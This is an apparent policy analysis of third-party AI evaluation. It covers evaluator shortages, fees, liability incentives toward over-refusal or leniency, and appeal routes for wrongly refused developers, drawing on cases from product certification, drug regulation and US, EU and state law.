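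Summit 7 sells CMMC services and wants the program back, but its argument is fairly good for July, though weaker for later years. The Pentagon expected demand to peak at 16,610 certificates a year, and 433 a month is only about 5,200 a year. Summit 7 expected the number of assessors to catch up by the end of 2027, which might have happened if the program had continued. There were already some waits in May, when one assessment firm told ExecutiveGov that its next opening was around November, though it added that earlier dates often came up.

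SBA estimated that a small firm could spend up to $593,800 in total if it needed an outside assessment, and up to $388,600 if it could assess itself. About two thirds of the cost would therefore remain without an outside evaluator, because the firm would still have to secure its computers. The assessment itself costs a small firm $30,000 to $50,000, according to PreVeil's *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal*, partly because the rules require three assessors regardless of the firm's size.

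Contractors now assess themselves, and the government checks some of them. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had received over 1,100 responses to its review and that more than half supported the pause. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, said that nothing can replace a third-party assessment but agreed that the program should cut duplicated paperwork. By late October, the Pentagon's task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

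In all three fields, officials responded to a real or supposed shortage by postponing a deadline or relaxing a check. A shortage of evaluators first hurts companies with safe products, but if it lasts, it can also leave the public less protected. A government that requires AI evaluations before there are enough evaluators may face the same choice. If it later suspends the requirement, evaluators that hired staff for it lose money and may be more reluctant to hire the next time.

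### How MET Laboratories opened a closed market

Sometimes evaluators are scarce because the rules keep new ones out. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, requires employers to use safety-tested versions of many kinds of equipment, including electrical equipment. Its early rules named two acceptable laboratories, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual. A manufacturer that found both too slow or expensive had no alternative, and a competing laboratory could not get onto the list by doing better work.

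MET Laboratories, a testing company in Baltimore, challenged this arrangement in court. In 1988 OSHA replaced the two names with published criteria that any laboratory could try to meet. A laboratory must now show that it has the equipment, staff and procedures for the tests it wants to do, and that it is independent of the manufacturers and of the employers who use the products. OSHA recognized the two original laboratories for five years, after which they had to meet the same criteria. MET became the first new laboratory in the program in 1989, and manufacturers can now choose among about 20.

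This is a good precedent for AI because OSHA added competitors without dropping the requirement to test. It worked partly because the laboratories tested against established product standards, which OSHA could use to judge a newcomer's work. A law naming two or three well-known AI evaluators would be quick to write but would repeat OSHA's original mistake.

Published criteria can also keep out small evaluators if they are expensive to meet. In food safety, a certifier that applies directly to the FDA for accreditation pays $53,440, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Announces FY 2026 User Fees* (2025). The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) noted that a CMMC assessment firm must meet 12 requirements before it can start. A large consulting firm can spread these costs over hundreds of clients, but a team of five specialists in biological weapons may have only two or three.

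AI evaluators also need computing power and access to models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In one joint test, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record doesn't show them running any models. Among the African projects, teams that designed their own evaluations but depended on others for computing or access had at most partial independence. A license would not have removed that dependence, and neither would free computing credits that a developer can withdraw.

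### How evaluation reaches developers that the law exempts

Most American requirements to hire an evaluator apply only to very large developers, but a small developer may still need an evaluation if its customers insist on one.

Certain defense contracts require Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and the requirement extends to subcontractors that handle the protected information. A small manufacturer that never deals with the Pentagon directly might still need a certificate to keep its main customer. A hospital chain or a bank could impose a similar requirement on its AI suppliers, which might then impose it on their own suppliers. An insurer could refuse to cover an unevaluated system, or charge so much that the developer has little choice but to have it evaluated.

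Desai notes that executives already use assessments when they choose AI vendors. A new offering from an accountants' association and a certification company combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. If large buyers come to expect these tests, a small developer will have to pay for four rounds a year.

Private requirements are harder to relax than legal ones. A legislature can exempt companies below a certain size, but it can't easily stop a bank from preferring suppliers with a certificate. The bank also has little reason to think about the cost, because the supplier pays it.

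The EU's AI Act covers small developers of high-risk systems, but it requires notified bodies to take their needs into account when setting assessment fees. The fees must be reduced in proportion to the developer's size and the size of its market. The act doesn't specify who covers the lost revenue. A notified body that loses money on every small client will probably serve its large ones first, so a small developer could pay less for its assessment but wait longer for it to start.

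The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses the shortage of evaluators more directly. It asks developers of the most advanced models to use qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions. One applies when a developer has looked early enough and still can't find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call open for 20 working days. Because of this exception, a shortage of evaluators does not by itself hold up a release. Smaller companies can also ask the EU's AI Office for support. But the exception gives a developer that wants to avoid evaluation a reason to search halfheartedly, or to offer terms that no good evaluator would accept.

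### The same fee and wait at two developers

Sedge and Tamarack are invented developers that each want to sell an AI system to hospitals, which will only buy certified systems. The evaluator charges each company $200,000 and takes six months. Each employee costs $200,000 a year.

Sedge has ten employees, who all work on this product, and no other income. It spends $2 million a year and has $1.5 million in the bank. After paying the fee and $1 million in wages during the wait, it has $300,000 left when the certificate arrives, enough for less than two months. Tamarack has 1,000 employees and spends $200 million a year. Twenty of its people work on the system, and the rest make products that are already on sale.

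| | Sedge | Tamarack |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation fee | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Wages during the wait | $1 million | $2 million |
| Total as a share of yearly spending | 60% | 1.1% |
| If the wait lasts eight months | Out of money | Slightly lower profits |

Tamarack loses more money in total, but only Sedge is in danger. Halving the fee would save Sedge $100,000, but finishing one month sooner would save it about $167,000. For a company like Sedge, a discount that makes the evaluator slower would do more harm than good.

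The example is a little unfair to evaluators. Sedge's staff could use part of the wait to improve the product or look for customers, and its investors might lend it more. But investors would first want to know when the evaluation will end, and the evaluator may not be able to tell them.

### Ways to make evaluation cheaper and faster

Lower fees for small developers are the simplest remedy, and they work best when someone other than the evaluator covers the discount. A common fund could pay the evaluator its full fee and charge Sedge less than Tamarack, so the evaluator would have no reason to leave Sedge until last. The fee should also depend on how much work the system needs. A discount must not mean a shallower evaluation, because a ten-person company can build something dangerous. A large developer might put a risky product in a small subsidiary to get the discount, so the fund would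 have to count the parent company's revenue.

Shared test facilities could help developers prepare for an evaluation. The EU co-funds facilities where companies can test AI for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities. The AI Act also lets small companies use regulatory sandboxes, where they develop a system under an authority's supervision, generally for free. If incomplete applications delay AI evaluations as much as notified bodies say they delay medical device reviews, such preparation could save months. But a facility that helps a developer pass should not also decide whether the developer has passed, and popular facilities may have queues too.

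Reusing earlier results would probably save the most, because many small developers build on a larger company's model. Once an evaluator has tested whether that model helps with chemical weapons, nobody should have to repeat the test for every product that uses it. Under FIPS 140, NIST charges $2,500 when a company puts its own brand on an already validated module, compared with at least $16,000 for a new one. SB 813's rule against duplicate audits follows the same idea.

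Reuse is riskier for AI than for encryption, because a small developer's changes to the model can easily invalidate the earlier result. A sensible rule would let the developer reuse results from tests that its changes could not have affected and pay only for the other tests, although someone competent has to decide which results still hold. Reuse also spreads the first evaluator's mistakes. Every product built on the model inherits the wrongful approval if the evaluator overlooked a danger, and wrongly failing the model hurts every small developer that depends on it.

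Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts evaluations from another's accredited evaluators, would let a developer avoid a queue at home. The AI Act allows foreign bodies to act as notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet equivalent requirements. But developers may go wherever approval is easiest. Joint assessments like the EU's reduce that risk, but they also slow designation. Governments may also refuse to let foreign evaluators examine advanced models, so mutual recognition would probably work better for evaluating hospital software than for testing hacking ability.

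Lighter accreditation for small evaluators would be the most direct way to increase supply. The accreditor could charge a low fee, recognize a team for one narrow kind of test, and observe its first few evaluations instead of requiring a long record, which no newcomer has. It should not relax the requirements for technical skill or security. Independence is the harder problem. Newcomers make the market more competitive, but they may have so few clients that they find it hardest to fail one. Giving them some of their first work through a neutral fund would help increase supply and protect their independence.

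## Why liability can push evaluators to refuse too much

An evaluator with enough staff and a fair fee may still refuse a safe system because it fears a lawsuit. Courts usually hold evaluators liable only for wrongful approvals, as French courts did with TÜV Rheinland over PIP's breast implants. Evaluators also have a reason to approve systems, because they want to keep paying clients.

### A threshold for approval

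Suppose Birch, a hypothetical evaluator, has tested a system and estimates that the probability it is unsafe is p. Birch would lose an amount A in damages, legal fees and reputation if it wrongly approved the system, and an amount R, mainly the client's future business, if it wrongly refused.

If Birch approves the system, its expected loss is p × A. If it refuses, its expected loss is (1 − p) × R, because refusing is only a mistake if the system is safe. Approval is the cheaper choice for Birch when p × A is less than (1 − p) × R, which rearranges to:

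p < R/(A + R)

Now suppose that society loses 10 from a wrongful approval and 1 from a wrongful refusal, in whatever units we like. The right threshold is then 1/11, so Birch should approve any system with less than about a 9% chance of being unsafe. But Birch will use its own losses, not society's:

| Birch's situation | A | R | Approves when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its losses match society's | 10 | 1 | 9% |
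| It fears lawsuits | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| It fears lawsuits and losing clients | 50 | 20 | 29% |

When 100 systems each have a 5% chance of being unsafe, Birch refuses them all if it fears only lawsuits. Society saves 50 because Birch stops about 5 unsafe systems, but loses 95 because it also stops about 95 safe ones. When 100 systems each have a 20% chance of being unsafe, Birch approves them all if it also fears losing clients. Society then loses 200, but would have lost only 80 if Birch had refused them.

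Birch has the same staff, tests and fear of lawsuits in both cases, but it is too strict when R is 1 and too lenient when R is 20, like the auditors in Gujarat who wanted to keep their clients. So we can't predict which way an evaluator will err from the size of its liability. That depends on the ratio of A to R, which should be 10 to 1 here. With A at 50, Birch would behave well if R were 5.

### What the threshold leaves out

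The formula treats p as fixed, but Birch can change it by running more tests. Fear of a lawsuit is a good reason to run them, and better testing reduces both kinds of error. This is the best argument for liability, and the formula leaves it out. Birch can also delay its decision, which postpones A and may do Birch little harm if the client can't go to another evaluator.

An evaluator also can't lose more than it owns. If Birch's assets are worth 5, then A is at most 5, no matter how many people the system hurts. With R at 1, Birch would approve systems with up to a 17% chance of being unsafe. So liability may leave a small evaluator too lenient about catastrophic risks.

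*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) adds that gatekeepers may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongdoing, and that several gatekeepers often work on the same transaction. An AI evaluator could respond to a lawsuit by adding disclaimers instead of tests. If three evaluators examine one model, each may assume the others will catch any problems.

Finally, developers can see how strict Birch is and decide whether to apply at all.

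### Gatekeeper liability and the clients who leave

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Accountants and lawyers are the usual examples. The threat of liability gives them a reason to turn wrongdoers away, but they may turn other people away as well.

In *Castaneda v. Olsher*, a mobile home park resident injured in a gang shootout sued the landlord for renting to gang members. The magazine Reason quotes the California Supreme Court's prediction that landlords who regularly faced such claims would tend to reject anyone who might be in a gang. The court therefore declined to impose a duty to turn away gang members. It had not measured this effect, but the prediction is plausible for AI too. An evaluator might decline every model trained on virology papers because examining them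 properly seems too risky.

Liability can also drive out good clients even when evaluators refuse no one. In *Gatekeeper Liability*, Hamdani (2003) argues that gatekeepers will raise their prices to cover the risk of liability, and that the higher prices may drive out only law-abiding clients.

Suppose a certificate is worth $250,000 to a careful developer, whose customers mostly trust it already, and $600,000 to a developer that is hiding a serious fault. Birch can't tell them apart and charges both $200,000. If liability raises the fee to $300,000, the careful developer leaves and the dishonest one stays. Hamdani also expects liability to make gatekeepers monitor their clients more closely, so the outcome depends on how well Birch can learn to spot the dishonest developer. The problem is probably worst in voluntary schemes like California's, because a developer can leave and still sell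 its product.

### What drug regulators get wrong

Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) don't pay damages for approving a bad drug, but critics think these officials face a similar imbalance. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* cites the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which temporarily paralyzed a small number of people. Such a mistake can end an official's career, so officials have reason to do almost anything to avoid it.

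How cautious a drug regulator should be depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo compared the harm from approving useless drugs with the harm from rejecting useful ones. The usual standard for a clinical trial allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. For pancreatic cancer, which few patients survive, they calculated that the best figure was 27.9%. (Neither percentage is a value of p.) According to the free-market group FEE, they also found the FDA slightly too lenient in some cases. An AI accreditor that demanded the same caution for a cancer-screening system and a shopping assistant would probably demand too much or too little for at least one of them.

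In Carpenter and Ting's model (*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, 2007), a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and can submit the product, pay for another experiment or give up. When a small firm submits after little testing, the regulator may suspect that it skipped experiments it couldn't afford, and reject a good product. Large firms get more of the wrongful approvals at this stage. After long testing the pattern reverses, because the regulator reasons that a small firm would have kept paying only for a product it believed in.

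Carpenter and Ting's data partly support their model. Of 1,071 drugs that the FDA approved, 6.1% later came off the market in at least one other highly developed country, which they treat as a sign of wrongful approval. Among larger firms' drugs with long development times, those from more experienced firms had fewer withdrawals, as the model predicted. The evidence on drugs with short development times is much weaker, with only one statistically significant result, based on 18 drugs.

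They did not test the prediction about wrongful refusals of small firms' products. They recommend measuring delay instead, because refused drugs leave so little evidence. They mention a well-known estimate that the late arrival of beta blockers, a type of heart drug, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year, but warn that it was not based on a rigorous method. Still, their reasoning should worry a small AI developer that applies early because its money is running out, since the evaluator may take the limited evidence in its application as a sign of a bad product.

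### A ship and an aircraft

In two English cases, judges decided how much liability an inspector should bear. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995), a ship carrying lead and zinc developed a crack in its hull. The ship's classification society, a private body that shipowners pay to inspect ships against safety rules, sent a surveyor. He first wanted permanent repairs in dry dock, but then accepted temporary ones and let the ship sail. It sank within days, along with cargo worth about $6 million.

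The law limited the shipowner's liability to roughly $500,000, so the cargo owners sued the society for the rest. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled four to one that the society owed them no duty of care, even if the surveyor had been careless. International rules already divided such losses between shipowners and cargo owners, who could both insure against them. The majority also feared that societies would become defensive and avoid surveying the ships that most needed it.

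*Perrett v Collins* (1998) concerned a light aircraft that an amateur had built from a kit, with a gearbox that didn't match the propeller. An inspector from a flying association certified it as fit to fly. It crashed on a test flight and injured a passenger, who sued. The Court of Appeal ruled that the inspector and the association owed him a duty of care, because he had suffered a physical injury rather than a commercial loss and the aircraft could not lawfully have flown without the inspector's approval.

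Both courts ruled only on whether a duty existed, so neither decided whether the inspector had been careless. The cases also don't show whether ship surveyors would have become defensive, or whether aircraft inspectors did. But the distinction between the two cases is sensible, and lawmakers could copy it for AI. A patient injured by a certified medical system is in much the same position as the passenger. A bank that loses money on a certified trading system is more like the cargo owners, because it can negotiate a contract and buy insurance. Letting the patient sue but not the bank would keep A high where people can't protect themselves and lower it elsewhere.

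### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 originally addressed the liability of developers, not evaluators. Under the March 2025 version, a developer could defeat a claim for personal injury or property damage by showing that a designated private body had certified the system at the time. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave the example of a company that put certified self-driving software on the road despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the bill would have prevented the family from suing either the company or the developer. The committee thought that certified developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for dangers, and that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients. The Consumer Attorneys of California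 added that courts could already consider whether a developer had met a good standard, so a special defense would matter most when the standard was bad.

The shield would have given certifiers reasons both to approve and to refuse. Developers would have paid a lot for near-immunity, so losing a client would have cost a certifier more, which raises R. But the attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm, which raises A. The bill had no such penalty for wrongly refusing a certificate, even though a refused developer would have faced lawsuits that its certified rivals were protected from.

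The bill's author then agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a victim could overcome this presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption was far weaker than immunity, since a negligence plaintiff normally has to present evidence of carelessness anyway. It could still have helped developers by making a certificate look like official proof of care.

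The presumption was gone by January 2026. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an amendment that became the final rule with small changes. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do. The final text on GovBuddy adds that the act does not make anyone liable solely for failing to follow a standard.

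The act has no rule on when a victim or a developer can sue an IVO. The Assembly committee quoted a letter about the companion bill in which trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called for auditors to face legal consequences for negligence. That would let developers hold auditors responsible for careless audits, but it might also make auditors more reluctant to pass developers.

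### Negligence, caps, insurance and fines

Under negligence liability, as Fathom explains, a defendant may have to pay if its conduct fell short of its duty of care and caused the injury. An evaluator that worked carefully and still missed a danger would owe nothing. In theory this is close to ideal, because it rewards good testing without punishing bad luck. But nobody has settled what a careful AI evaluation involves, and a jury would judge the evaluator after a disaster, when the danger looks obvious. Birch might therefore refuse borderline systems for fear of being found negligent even if its work was good. Clearer standards would reduce that fear, but negligence claims by victims don't directly address wrongful refusals.

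A cap on damages lowers A. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* proposes a version for securities fraud in which gatekeepers would pay even if they had been careful, but could limit their share to a percentage they disclose in advance. Investors could then see how much of the risk each gatekeeper had accepted.

A cap on damages can be dangerous when clients choose and pay the evaluator. If Birch fears only lawsuits, capping A at 10 raises its threshold from 2% to the ideal 9%. If it also fears losing clients, the same cap raises its threshold from 29% to 67%, so it would approve some systems more likely than not to be unsafe. Lawmakers should therefore reform how evaluators are paid before they cap damages.

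Insurance replaces a rare, ruinous loss with a regular premium, so Birch could survive an honest mistake and victims would get paid even if Birch had few assets. But if the premium didn't depend on what Birch approved, A would shrink to little more than the part of each claim that Birch had to pay itself, and Birch would approve too much. An insurer can prevent this by charging more after bad approvals or checking Birch's work. However, the insurer pays only for wrongful approvals, so it will favor refusal whenever there is doubt. It may also exclude unfamiliar kinds of AI from the policy, and Birch would then probably stop evaluating them.

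Fines are the easiest of the four to use against both errors. A regulator could fine Birch for approving a system without proper tests, and also for refusing one without evidence. But wrongful refusals are difficult to find. Suppose Birch fears lawsuits but not losing clients, so that A is 50 and R is 1. A fine that added 4 to R on average would give Birch the right threshold. If the regulator discovers only one wrongful refusal in 20, the fine has to be 80, which is more than Birch loses from a wrongful approval. If repeat tests let the regulator discover half of them, a fine of 8 is enough.

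Fines for delay are simpler because a missed deadline is easy to verify, but they can cause wrongful approvals. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter described research in which doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could increase a reviewer's error fourfold or more. At the FDA, the penalty was mostly criticism from investors, analysts and patient groups as the deadline approached, but a fine could have the same effect on a private evaluator. Fining Birch for leaving a file untouched for months would be safer than fining it for missing a deadline while its tests are still finding problems.

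## What a wrongly refused developer can do

Fining an evaluator for a wrongful refusal may protect the next developer, but it doesn't give the refused developer a certificate. Suppose Sedge, the ten-person company with an AI system for hospitals, is wrongly refused after six months and has less than two months of money left.

Sedge can object in several ways, but few of them come with a deadline.

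| Step | Who decides | The most Sedge can get | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | The evaluator | A list of faults to fix | No general limit |
| Internal appeal | Uninvolved people at the evaluator | A certificate | No general limit |
| Complaint to the accreditor | The accreditor | Action against the evaluator | Set by the accreditor |
| Second evaluator | Another evaluator | A certificate | About six months |
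| Public authority | An official | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| Court | A judge | An order or damages | Often years |

### Reasons and an internal appeal

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers, gives Sedge some rights. According to an IECEx checklist of the standard's clauses, the evaluator must tell its client about every fault it finds. If the client wants to continue, the evaluator must explain which further tests would show that the faults are gone. If it refuses the certificate, it must give reasons.

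It is harder to give good reasons for refusing an AI system than for refusing a kettle. Sedge would learn almost nothing from the phrase "inadequate safeguards". It needs to know what the evaluator asked the system to do, how often the system failed, under what settings, and how many failures the evaluator would have accepted. The evaluator may reasonably keep the exact wording of its tests secret, so that Sedge can't simply train the system to pass them, provided that whoever hears the appeal can see that wording.

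The AI Act has a stricter rule for refusals based on the data used to train a system. The notified body's decision must explain what was wrong with the data, and the developer must retrain the system before applying again.

Sedge can also appeal. The evaluator must have a written process for appeals, acknowledge each one, gather the necessary information and give formal notice of the outcome. People who took no part in the original certification must decide the appeal, or at least review and approve the decision. Nobody who has worked for Sedge or advised it in the past two years may fill either role, which guards against favoritism towards the client.

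The standard has no similar protection against favoritism towards the evaluator. The people who hear the appeal may work alongside those who refused the certificate, and their employer could be sued if the system later hurts someone. An internal appeal is therefore a good way to correct a misread result or a missing document, but it is less likely to correct a refusal that came from the evaluator's general caution.

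ISO/IEC 17065 also sets no time limit for deciding an appeal. An evaluator could take three months and still comply, and by then Sedge would have run out of money.

### The AI Act's appeal procedure

The text of EU law goes further than the international standard. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions "shall be available" under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't specify who must provide it, who hears the appeal, what they can order or how quickly they must decide.

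Other EU product laws are a little clearer. The Radio Equipment Directive, in its chapter on *Notification of Conformity Assessment Bodies*, requires member states to ensure that an appeal is available. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, imposes the same duty, as reproduced in Springflod's *Article 48 Appeal against decisions of notified bodies* (2024). A developer with no way to appeal can at least blame its government under those laws, whereas under the AI Act the government could reply that the notified body's internal process is enough.

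Germany passed its law implementing the AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), in July 2026. It specifies in some detail who supervises notified bodies. For biometric systems, the national accreditor assesses and monitors these bodies, and the federal office for information security designates them for now. That office can attach conditions to a designation, limit it in time or reserve the right to revoke it.

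The law creates no procedure for appealing a notified body's decision. Germany's telecoms regulator runs a central office for complaints about breaches of the AI Act, but the law doesn't give it the power to overturn a refusal. The maker of a refused face recognition system would probably have to appeal to the notified body itself and then sue in the civil courts.

Poland's law, also from July, provides a fuller appeal against decisions by a public authority, the state AI commission. According to the text from the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, a company has a month to appeal and pays a fixed fee of 1,000 złoty. A specialized court in Warsaw hears the case and can annul or change the decision. It can also limit who sees trade secrets in the evidence. These appeal rules don't cover refusals by private notified bodies, and they set no deadline for the judges.

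Developers have had little chance to test any of this. The EU amended the AI Act in July, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) states that countries were late in setting up their systems for assessing products. Governments that are still working out the details could name an appeal body and give it a deadline.

### Complaining to the accreditor

If the evaluator rejects Sedge's appeal, Sedge can complain to the accreditor, though it may have to take the complaint to the evaluator first. For example, when someone complains to India's accreditor, NABCB, about a certified company, NABCB's *Complaints Appeals Dispute Procedure* (2026) sends the complaint to the company's certifier. NABCB takes it further only if the certifier's answer doesn't satisfy the complainant. People who weren't involved in the matter must make or approve the final decision.

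An accreditor can order an evaluator to correct its procedures, limit the kinds of work it may do, or suspend it. But the accreditor can't issue the certificate, so a developer could win its complaint and still be unable to sell its product. Complaints are more useful for showing a pattern. A single complaint may come from a developer with a bad product, but the accreditor should investigate if five developers describe the same unexplained delays.

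In California, Sedge would complain to the Government Operations Agency. The final text of SB 813 on GovBuddy lists grounds for suspending an IVO but gives developers no way to appeal an IVO's refusal. The omission is understandable because nobody needs an IVO's approval to release a system in the state. Sedge could legally start selling its system the day after being refused, but the hospitals wouldn't buy it.

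The agency could still fill part of this gap. It must align its procedures with existing audit standards where practicable. Before it designates the first IVO, it could take the obvious step of requiring an internal appeal like the one in ISO/IEC 17065.

The June draft of the federal Great American AI Act would have given developers a right to reply but no appeal. Under the U.S. House text, a developer would have had 30 days after an audit to report the main findings and its response. The IVO itself would have judged that response.

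The draft would leave the developer two other options. Expert panels would advise the director on revoking IVOs' licenses, and the developer could presumably give them evidence that an IVO's methods produce false alarms. The developer could apparently also sue over sales it lost because of a careless report, since the IVO's immunity covers only claims for losses from a catastrophe.

### Second opinions and shopping for a lenient evaluator

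A wrongly refused developer's most direct remedy is to apply to a second evaluator, which can retest the system and certify it, but the developer of a dangerous system can do the same.

Suppose every evaluator wrongly approves 10% of unsafe systems and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The rules for second opinions then make a large difference:

| After a refusal | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems refused |
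|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 10% | 10% |
| The developer may try two more evaluators and needs one pass | 27% | 0.1% |
| A neutral body assigns two more evaluators, and both must pass the system | 11% | 1.9% |

Letting developers shop freely among evaluators almost eliminates wrongful refusals but nearly triples wrongful approvals. Assigned second opinions prevent about four fifths of wrongful refusals and barely increase wrongful approvals. In practice, shopping would be worse than the table shows, because developers would look for lenient evaluators instead of picking at random. Assigned second opinions would also help less, because evaluators who use similar tests tend to make the same mistakes.

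Under the AI Act, a developer applying to a notified body must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another one, so it can't apply to several at once. It can apply to a second one after a refusal, but notified bodies must tell each other about the approvals they refuse. Germany can fine a notified body up to €50,000 for failing to share this information.

Telling the second evaluator about an earlier refusal makes the refusal harder to hide, but it could also bias the second opinion, because an evaluator that knows about the refusal will look foolish if it passes the system and something goes wrong. It would be better for the developer to report the refusal to the accreditor, which would assign the second evaluator without telling it the first result. After recording its own findings, the second evaluator could see the earlier ones in case it had missed something.

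The second evaluation also needs funding, because Sedge can't afford another $200,000 and six months of wages. If the first evaluator had to pay whenever its refusal was overturned, it might become reluctant to refuse anything, so a common fund is a better source. The second evaluator could repeat only the tests that Sedge failed. That might take weeks instead of months, so Sedge might be able to keep paying wages until the retest was done.

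### Three disputes over private approval

Courts have sometimes helped companies that private bodies kept out of a market, but slowly.

*Fra.bo* concerned an Italian maker of copper fittings for water pipes. The company held a certificate from DVGW, a private German association for the gas and water industry. DVGW introduced a new 3,000-hour test and canceled the certificate in 2005 because Fra.bo hadn't submitted a positive result. It also rejected a report on a different test, which came from an Italian laboratory that DVGW had not itself approved.

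German law presumed that products with DVGW's certificate were compliant. It didn't require the certificate, but fittings without one were very hard to sell. In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the EU's rules on the free movement of goods, which normally bind governments, applied to DVGW in these circumstances. The ruling came seven years after DVGW cancelled the certificate, and it left the German courts to decide whether the cancellation was right.

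This precedent could matter for AI certificates that are voluntary in law but necessary in practice. A certifier can't necessarily avoid EU law by pointing out that certification is optional. An AI system sold as an online service would fall under separate rules on services, which the court had already applied to some private bodies, such as sports federations.

In the 1961 American case *Radiant Burners*, a company that made a gas heater submitted it twice to the American Gas Association, which refused its seal of approval both times. Gas utilities wouldn't supply gas for heaters without the seal. The company claimed that its heater was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the association had no objective tests, and that competitors influenced the results.

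The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead under antitrust law without finding that the claims were true. The refusal was so damaging because the utilities had allegedly agreed to deny gas to anyone without the seal. Sedge has no such claim if each hospital independently decides to buy only certified AI, but it might have one if hospitals, evaluators and rival developers had agreed on this. Later decisions made these claims harder to win against bodies with a genuine safety purpose and fair procedures.

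The *Hydrolevel* case shows how a competitor can misuse a respected organization from inside. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water got too low. Unlike the market leader's device, it had a time delay. In 1971 a vice president of the market leader, who also sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), helped write a letter asking whether such a delay met ASME's safety code. The committee's chairman also helped with the letter and then drafted the reply. The market leader's sales staff used that reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

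The Supreme Court held ASME liable in 1982, by six votes to three, because the men had acted with its apparent authority, even though ASME had not known about the scheme and gained nothing from it. A jury had set the damages at $3.3 million, which antitrust law requires to be tripled, but an appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount.

Hydrolevel had not applied for a certificate, but a bad interpretation of a standard can hurt a company as much as a refusal. AI committees face the same risk because they need experts, many of whom work for competitors. Engineers from rival companies can give SB 813's working groups useful advice on standards, but none of them should answer questions about a competitor's system.

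### The right to fair procedure

Courts in several American states have developed a right to fair procedure when a private body controls access to someone's livelihood. This right can apply even if no statute mentions it, and Sedge may be able to rely on it without proving a conspiracy.

California's version is especially relevant to IVOs. In *Pinsker* (1974), which involved an orthodontist refused membership of a professional society, the state's Supreme Court required such decisions to be rational and made by a fair procedure. The applicant should at least learn the reasons for a refusal and have a chance to respond. In *Potvin* (2000), the same court extended the right to fair procedure to a doctor whom an insurer had dropped from its lists, even though his contract let the insurer drop him without a reason. The doctor first had to show that the insurer was so powerful that being dropped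 would significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practice.

Sedge would have a reasonable argument if every hospital in the state relied on one IVO, but a much weaker one if six IVOs offered the same service, because Sedge could go to another. Competition among IVOs would therefore give developers more choice but probably less protection in court.

Even a developer with this right may not get its certificate. A trial judge ordered an accreditor to restore a massage school's accreditation and pay more than $400,000. A federal appeal court reversed this in 2015 because the accreditor had good evidence for its decision, and warned judges against replacing an accreditor's professional judgment with their own. Judges will probably be even less willing to overrule an AI evaluator's judgment about chemical weapons. They are better at noticing when an evaluator gave no reasons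 or ignored its own rules.

### When the government refuses

A developer is in a stronger legal position when a federal agency refuses it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general American law on agency decisions, usually requires an agency to give at least brief reasons for denying an application. A court can set aside an arbitrary refusal or order an agency that has delayed unreasonably to act.

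These rules would normally cover a refusal under the MONITOR Act or an emergency order under the SAFE AI draft, unless Congress changed that in the final law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act instead offered a quick hearing and then a chance to go to court.

The usual remedy is also limited, because a judge who finds a refusal arbitrary will generally send the case back to the agency, which can refuse again with better reasons. Judges tend to defer to agencies on scientific predictions, even after *Loper Bright*. Under the MONITOR Act, the model would stay off the market throughout this process. Congress could give the court a deadline and let it allow a limited release in the meantime.

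### Limits on giving private bodies the final say

The US Constitution also limits the government power Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set working hours for the whole industry, including producers who disagreed. Four years later it upheld a revised law that let industry boards propose coal prices, because a public commission supervised the boards and made the decisions.

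The Court applied the same idea in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company helped calculate the charges that pay for a federal telecoms program. The Court allowed this because the company advised the Federal Communications Commission, which kept the authority to decide.

The timing of the government's review can also matter. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure. The SEC could have reviewed the expulsion only after it took effect, when Alpine might already have gone out of business. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for seeking a review had passed. The ruling was preliminary and covered only one firm, but Sedge's position would be very similar if a federal law gave an IVO a veto.

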